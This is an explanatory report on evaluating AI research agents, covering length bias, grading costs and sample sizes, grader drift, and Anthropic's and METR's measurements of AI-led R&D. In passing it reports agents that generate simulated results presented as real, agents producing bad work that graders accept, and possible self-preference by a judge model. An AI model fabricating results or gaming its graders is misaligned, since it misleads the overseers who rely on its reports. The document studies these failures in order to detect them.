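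In one stage of *MLR-Bench*, three models wrote papers from the same experimental results on ten tasks. The judges gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's papers an average of 6.05 for soundness and o4-mini's 5.05. Chen and colleagues attributed o4-mini's weaker results partly to its terse style, and Gemini's success partly to its detailed formal explanations. Some of that extra credit may have been fair, since a fuller account of a method is easier to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the two judges, so self-preference may have contributed to the gap.

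#### Adjusting for length

Evaluators can try to remove the effect of length from pairwise comparisons by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model:

log(odds that A beats B) = quality of A − quality of B + β × length difference

The odds are the number of wins for each loss, and β measures how strongly length affects the graders' choices. A program estimates β and every agent's quality together from the recorded results. The evaluators then publish ratings based on quality alone. They can also add terms like the one for length to account for headings, lists or other formatting, as Scale AI does on its leaderboard.

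Suppose agents A and B are compared 400 times. To keep the arithmetic simple, the length difference is 1 if A's report is longer and −1 if B's is longer.

| | Comparisons | A's wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's report is longer | 300 | 240 | 4 to 1 |
| B's report is longer | 100 | 50 | 1 to 1 |

The model has to satisfy two equations, where *gap* is the quality of A minus the quality of B:

log 4 = gap + β

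log 1 = gap − β

Adding them gives gap = β = log 2. A's quality doubles its odds of winning, and being longer doubles them again. If the reports were equally long, the model predicts that A would win 67% of the time (odds of 2 to 1), not the 72.5% it actually won. On the Elo scale, A's lead shrinks from 168 points to 120.

#### When the adjustment goes too far

The calculation shows that longer reports won more often, but not why. If the extra length was padding, 120 is the better figure. But A's longer reports may have won because they covered risks that B's missed. The adjustment would then take away credit that A earned, and 168 would be the better figure. A study with more experiments takes more space to describe, so this error is especially likely in research.

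The data may not separate length from quality. If A's report had been longer in all 400 comparisons, its wins could have come from length, quality or any mixture of the two. If the data included other agents, the program would estimate β from their comparisons, but that estimate may not apply to A, because an extra page may be useful in one agent's reports and padding in another's.

An adjustment can also do too little, because evaluators can adjust only for features they measure, and a confident tone is harder to measure than the number of words or headings. The adjustment also doesn't reveal fabricated results, which can appear in a short, plain report.

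A more direct test is to change the presentation while keeping the content fixed. An editor could cut repetition from a report without removing any evidence, and separate graders could then score the two versions. If the shorter one got a lower grade, length alone would be the likely reason. The papers from the shadow evaluations would suit this test, since the agents rewrote their finished drafts to be more readable. The editing takes time, and someone has to check that no substance was lost, but a sample of reports is enough to show whether the graders have a serious problem.

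### What each remedy catches

No single check deals with every way in which work can look better than it is.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every number to a log | Results with no run behind them | Badly designed experiments | Complete logs and time to search them |
| Rerun the code | Typed-in numbers and broken programs | Programs that generate fake data | Computing for the repeated experiments |
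| Grade claims apart from presentation | Confident claims with weak support | Convincing fabricated evidence | An extra grading step |
| Judge the work after use | Ideas and advice that fail in practice | Good ideas that someone carried out badly | Months of work and delay |

**Tracing numbers.** A grader can check a figure in the report by searching the logs for the run that produced it. This works best if the system records the logs automatically, because an agent that writes its own logs can repeat a mistake in them. *Into the Unknown* includes such checks in its integrity rubric. Grading its 135 submissions took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes each, while the agents spent an average of more than 14 hours on each one. The 28 minutes covers the whole rubric, so checking the numbers alone should be quicker.

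Rerunning an agent's code gives stronger evidence that the software works than a log does, but the results may still not be real. The agents in *MLR-Bench* sometimes wrote programs that generated simulated results, and such a program may reproduce its numbers perfectly. Someone still has to read the code to see where the data came from. Repeating everything would also take a lot of processor time, since the TabPFN and Personas agents used hundreds of hours of it. Evaluators could rerun only the experiment behind the main conclusion.

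**Separating claims from presentation.** One person or model can list a report's claims in plain language, with the evidence offered for each, and another can grade the list without seeing the original. Scoring clarity and soundness separately takes less work. This helped in *MLR-Bench*, where a single average would have hidden that papers read well while their experiments were worthless. But the soundness scores still varied with the writer when the experiments were the same, so separate scores don't fully remove the influence of presentation. For some work, such as a stage plan that a crew must follow at a glance, presentation is part of the job and deserves credit.

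**Judging after use.** Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out each idea, and $50 for each review. Each idea took an average of 103 hours and had about four reviews, so it cost nearly $2,900 before computing costs. Even so, 43 ideas were too few to establish whether the human or AI ideas turned out better. Only one researcher carried out each idea, so the study couldn't separate a bad idea from a bad attempt at it. When people will use the work anyway, such as a report written for a client, evaluators can get similar evidence more cheaply by asking the users later whether the work proved right.

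Evaluators who can't check everything can check a random sample, provided they also check the most important results separately. If a tenth of the numbers in a long report are invented, tracing 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one invented number. If only one in a hundred is invented, the chance is about 18%, and the headline result could be among the invented numbers the sample misses.

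## Cost, sample size and trends over time

An evaluator who spends a day tracing the numbers in one report has less time to grade others, and a conclusion drawn from very few reports can easily be wrong by chance. The time each grade takes therefore limits how precisely evaluators can measure an agent's performance or any improvement in it.

### What one grade costs

Published costs come in different units, but most are far enough apart to compare:

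| Grader | Example | Cost of grading |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, comparing two outputs | GDPval | Over an hour per comparison |
| Expert with a rubric | PaperBench | Tens of hours per attempt |
| Model with a rubric | PaperBench | About $66 per attempt |
| Agent grader with a rubric | *Into the Unknown* | 28 minutes of machine time per submission |
| Researchers reading logs | Shadow evaluations | Over 100 hours for the study |
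| Experts, after someone carries out the idea | Si and colleagues' study | Nearly $2,900 per idea |

A continuous score usually costs little to compute once the agent has finished, apart from any processor time that the metric needs.

GDPval's 1,980 expert comparisons per model would take one person roughly a year of full-time work. PaperBench gives the most direct cost comparison because experts and a model graded the same kind of work. At an illustrative $50 an hour, 30 hours of expert grading would cost $1,500, about 23 times as much as grading by the model.

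Model graders also save time. An expert who spent only five hours on each of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* would need 675 hours, or about 17 working weeks, compared with 63 hours for the model.

These figures leave out the cost of preparing to grade. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, and the rubric is needed whether a person or a model does the grading. This cost matters less as more agents attempt the same task.

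Grading isn't always the main expense. Each agent in the shadow evaluations had $3,000 of model credit. If an expert's review cost $1,500, replacing the expert with a free grader would cut the total cost by only a third. Cheaper grading saves a larger share of the total when the attempts are also cheap, as with memos and presentations.

### How many grades an evaluation needs

Suppose an agent wins a share *p* of its *n* comparisons with a professional. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

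margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest at p = 0.5, so evaluators who don't know the win rate in advance can plan for that case. For a margin of 5 percentage points, they need:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

At an hour each, 384 comparisons take nearly ten working weeks. Halving the margin takes four times as many:

| Margin of error | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
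| 10 points | 96 |
| 5 points | 384 |
| 2 points | 2,401 |
| 1 point | 9,604 |

Measuring the difference between two agents takes more comparisons than measuring one agent's score. If evaluators test the agents on separate sets of tasks, each agent needs about 768 comparisons for a 5-point margin on the difference. Giving both agents the same tasks usually reduces that number, because a hard task tends to lower both scores.

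#### Repeated gradings of the same task

Grades of the same task are rarely independent. If one of GDPval's tasks happens to suit a model, all nine comparisons on that task are likely to go its way. The effective number of comparisons is roughly:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of comparisons per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between two comparisons on the same task. If *ρ* is 0.3, for example, GDPval's 1,980 comparisons are equivalent to about 582 independent ones (1,980 / 3.4). The margin of error is then about 4 points, compared with 2 points if all 1,980 were independent.

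Evaluators with a fixed budget therefore learn more about an agent's average performance by adding tasks than by grading the same tasks again. With the same correlation, 387 comparisons spread over 43 tasks would give a margin of error of about 9 points, whereas one comparison on each of 387 tasks would give about 5. Evaluators still need to grade some tasks more than once to measure reliability.

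#### Very small samples

Research evaluations fall far short of these numbers. Running 384 shadow evaluations would cost about $1.15 million in model credit alone, and the evaluators would have to find 384 unpublished papers whose authors were willing to help.

With two papers, chance matters a great deal. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still get two rejections 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). At 95% confidence, two rejections out of two are compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 78%. Each agent in *Into the Unknown* made 15 attempts and had none accepted, which lowers the upper limit to about 18%. These limits treat the chosen questions as a random sample of research, which they weren't, and assume that the grader made no mistakes.

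### Correcting many model grades with a few expert grades

Evaluators don't have to choose between a few good grades and many doubtful ones. They can have a model grade a large set of outputs and experts grade a small random sample, which the model grades too. The sample shows how far the model's average is from the experts':

estimate = mean model grade on the large set + mean (expert grade − model grade) on the small set

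Suppose a grading model passes 46% of 2,000 outputs. Both the model and experts grade another 100 outputs from the same source, and the model passes 44 while the experts pass 35. The model's pass rate is 9 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 outputs is 46 − 9 = 37%.

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Unlike the correction based on sensitivity and specificity, it also works for scores on a scale, and evaluators don't have to estimate the two error rates separately. But the 100 outputs must be a random sample of the work under evaluation. If the experts grade only the shorter reports, the correction may be wrong for the longer ones. Any mistakes the experts make also carry over into the estimate.

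#### When the model's grades help

The model's grades can make the estimate more or less precise, depending on how often the model and the experts disagree. A precise estimate has a small standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

Suppose half of the outputs pass. With 100 expert grades and no model, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100), or 0.050.

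Now add 2,000 model grades. Assume that the model also passes half of the outputs and is too lenient as often as it is too harsh. The expert grade minus the model grade is then 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they disagree, so its variance equals the disagreement rate *d*. The combined standard error is:

standard error = √(0.25 / 2,000 + d / 100)

The standard error falls to about 0.036 if the two disagree on 12% of outputs, but rises to about 0.059 if they disagree on 34%, in which case the evaluators would have done better to ignore the model. Using the model reduces the error only when the disagreement rate is below about 24%. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, so its disagreement rate would be too high if every disagreement were a complete reversal.

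The break-even point is lower when most outputs fail. If only 10% pass, the model helps only if it disagrees with the experts on fewer than about 9% of outputs.

A weighted version avoids the loss. It multiplies every model grade in the formula by a weight *w*. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the expert grades, and with a weight of 1, it is the same as before. In this example, the best weight is:

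w = (0.25 − d / 2) / (0.25 × 1.05)

The 1.05 allows for chance error in the 2,000 model grades. The results are:

| Disagreement rate | Standard error, unweighted | Best weight | Standard error, weighted | Expert grades needed for the same precision without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.034 | 222 |
| 34% | 0.059 | 0.30 | 0.047 | 111 |

The better grader's 2,000 grades are worth about 122 extra expert grades, and the worse grader's are worth only 11. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the weight from the same 100 outputs, so the gain is slightly smaller, and a nearly useless grader could cause a small loss.

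For 2,000 short answers, needing 122 fewer expert grades could easily save more than the model costs. The model can't help much with shadow evaluations, because there is no large set of finished papers for it to grade.

### When the grader changes

Grader drift is a change over time in how strictly or accurately a grader judges. It can look exactly like a change in the agents. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 30%. The grader accepts 90% of good work throughout, but the share of bad work it rejects falls from 80% to 60%. The observed success rates are:

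before: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 41%

after: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 55%

A chart would show a 14-point improvement, although the agent hasn't changed.

Drift in the grader can also hide progress. Suppose the grader consistently accepts 90% of good work, but the share of bad work it rejects rises from 60% to 80%. If true success climbs from 30% to 45% over the same period, the observed success rate would still fall from 55% to about 52%.

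Scores can drift when an evaluator switches to a newer grading model or rewrites the prompt. People's standards change too, which may be one reason the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted.

#### Regrading old outputs

The main safeguard is to keep the old outputs and have the new grader grade them again. In the first example, the results would be:

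| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 41% | 55% |
| New outputs | – | 55% |

The new grader gives both sets of outputs the same pass rate, so the apparent improvement came from the change of grader. If the new grader had passed 48% of the old outputs, a 7-point difference between the old and new outputs would remain.

To regrade work later, evaluators have to store everything the grader needs, including any code and logs. They can often regrade a random sample instead of the whole archive.

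This check can miss cases where the grader stays the same but the agents get better at producing bad work that it accepts, as in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. To detect this, evaluators need expert grades of the new outputs.

### Anthropic's open-ended coding sessions

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports a trend for its own staff's work with Claude Code, sorting sessions by difficulty into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. Open-ended problems have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like.

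Claude's success rate on these problems rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such session, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. That took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days.

A Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. This gives the judge some evidence from the user's behaviour as well as from the agent's account of its work. But users who trust the agent more may check and correct its work less, which would raise the measured success rate even if the work were no better. A fault that appears a week later also wouldn't count against the session.

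Anthropic gives no figures for how often the judge agrees with the engineers and doesn't say whether the same version of Claude judged every month. It reports that staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less over the past year. This is consistent with the rising success rate but isn't independent evidence for it, because the definition of success also depends on corrections.

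#### Could the judge explain the rise?

Drift in the judge alone is unlikely to explain a 50-point rise. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successful sessions and at first rejects 90% of unsuccessful ones. An observed success rate of 26% then implies a true rate of 20%. If the true rate had stayed at 20%, the share of unsuccessful sessions the judge rejects would have had to fall from 90% to about 28% by May to produce an observed rate of 76%.

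A smaller drift would leave most of the improvement intact. If the judge came to reject only half of the unsuccessful sessions, the true success rate in May would still be (0.76 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1), or 65%. These figures show that a judge would have to become much worse to produce the whole trend, but they don't show what the true rates were, because the starting error rates are invented.

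#### Could the work have changed?

Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations. The "open-ended" category is broad, and its mix of problems can change. Suppose Claude solves 80% of the easier open-ended problems and 20% of the harder ones. If the easier problems grew from 10% to 50% of the category, the success rate would rise from 26% to 50% without any improvement in Claude. The easier problems would have to make up 93% of the category for the rate to reach 76%.

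Engineers may instead have given agents harder problems as they learned what the agents could do, in which case the published trend understates the improvement.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how quickly the work people do with Claude Code can change. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what a freelancer might charge, rose by 27%.

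Even a shift that large may change an overall success rate only slightly. If repairs succeeded 50% of the time and all other work 70%, the fall in repairs would raise the overall rate from 63% to 66%. Evaluators can remove this effect by calculating success for each kind of work and averaging the results with the same weights every month. This works only if the categories are narrow enough that difficulty within each stays about the same.

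#### How much the definition matters

The same study measures success in two ways. *Judged success* requires a model to judge, from the transcript, that the person achieved what they set out to do. *Verified success* also requires at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matches the task, or explicit confirmation from the user.

Among sessions in which people in software occupations produced code, 34% were verified successes, while the model rated 89% as at least partial successes. Much of that gap may be work that succeeded without leaving hard evidence or succeeded only in part. A trend in either figure could be informative, but a chart that switched from one to the other would be misleading.

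Verification also depends partly on users' habits. People in management occupations had slightly higher verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they asked for.

Anthropic checked some of this study's classifications against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This supports the model's labels for the type of work, but it doesn't show whether the model can classify success correctly. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code.

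### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes ways for the public to follow how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide up their computing power. To track the first over time, Anthropic created the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

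The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines AL3 as the level where AI collaborates, performing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as the level where AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

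*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's announcement, describes how the company measured automation in its AI development work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks in July 2026 from internal records, including Slack messages. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation level.

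#### What the index can miss

Anthropic calls the index a prototype. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that AI developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A separate grader can catch some of the investigator's mistakes, but two versions of Claude may make some of the same mistakes.

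The sample is large enough that chance is a minor concern. Even if each of the 378 detailed categories counted as only one independent observation, the margin of error on the 26% figure would be about 4 percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is where the grader draws the line between close direction and supervision. So much work is at AL3 that a slightly more generous reading of "most of a task" could move many categories into AL4.

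The index can also rise without Claude taking over any work that people used to lead. Suppose people lead all 100 of a team's tasks. With Claude, the team takes on 35 more tasks that it would otherwise have skipped, and Claude leads all of them. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. Something similar happens at Anthropic, where staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and fix problems they had long put off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

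#### Extrapolating the index

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

The projection depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 51% in February 2027. If instead the level of autonomy Claude can manage varies across tasks along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up at a steady pace, the same two figures imply about 85% by February 2027, because the middle of the curve, where tasks are most concentrated, is about to cross the AL4 line.

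A rise over six months is weak evidence for either model. Both models also predict only how much work Claude will lead. The measured share of fully autonomous work is still zero, so there is no trend from which to extrapolate full automation.

### METR's outside assessment

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. It had access to internal data and held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is relevant to both of Anthropic's series, but it instead measures how fast the company's models are improving.

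METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR's main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, that index has grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but with significant uncertainty.

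These results don't validate the 26% figure, since the share of work that AI leads and the speed of progress are different quantities. Suppose all research tasks once took equal time and had to happen one after another. If the 26% that Claude leads now took no time at all, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the overall pace, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. This fits staff reports to METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assistance and much less from fully autonomous contributions.

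Other measures of the same company give larger numbers. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with access to Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR also found such self-reports hard to interpret.

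Anthropic's figures can also understate progress. METR reviewed the risk report the company published in August and found that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it model access and free usage.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work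 harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

Checking the index would take fairly little work. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor metrics like this one. If they rated a random 100 of the 378 detailed categories without seeing Claude's ratings, they could estimate the share at AL4 to within about 9 percentage points. They could also rate the same categories from February's records to see whether they too find a rise from almost nothing.
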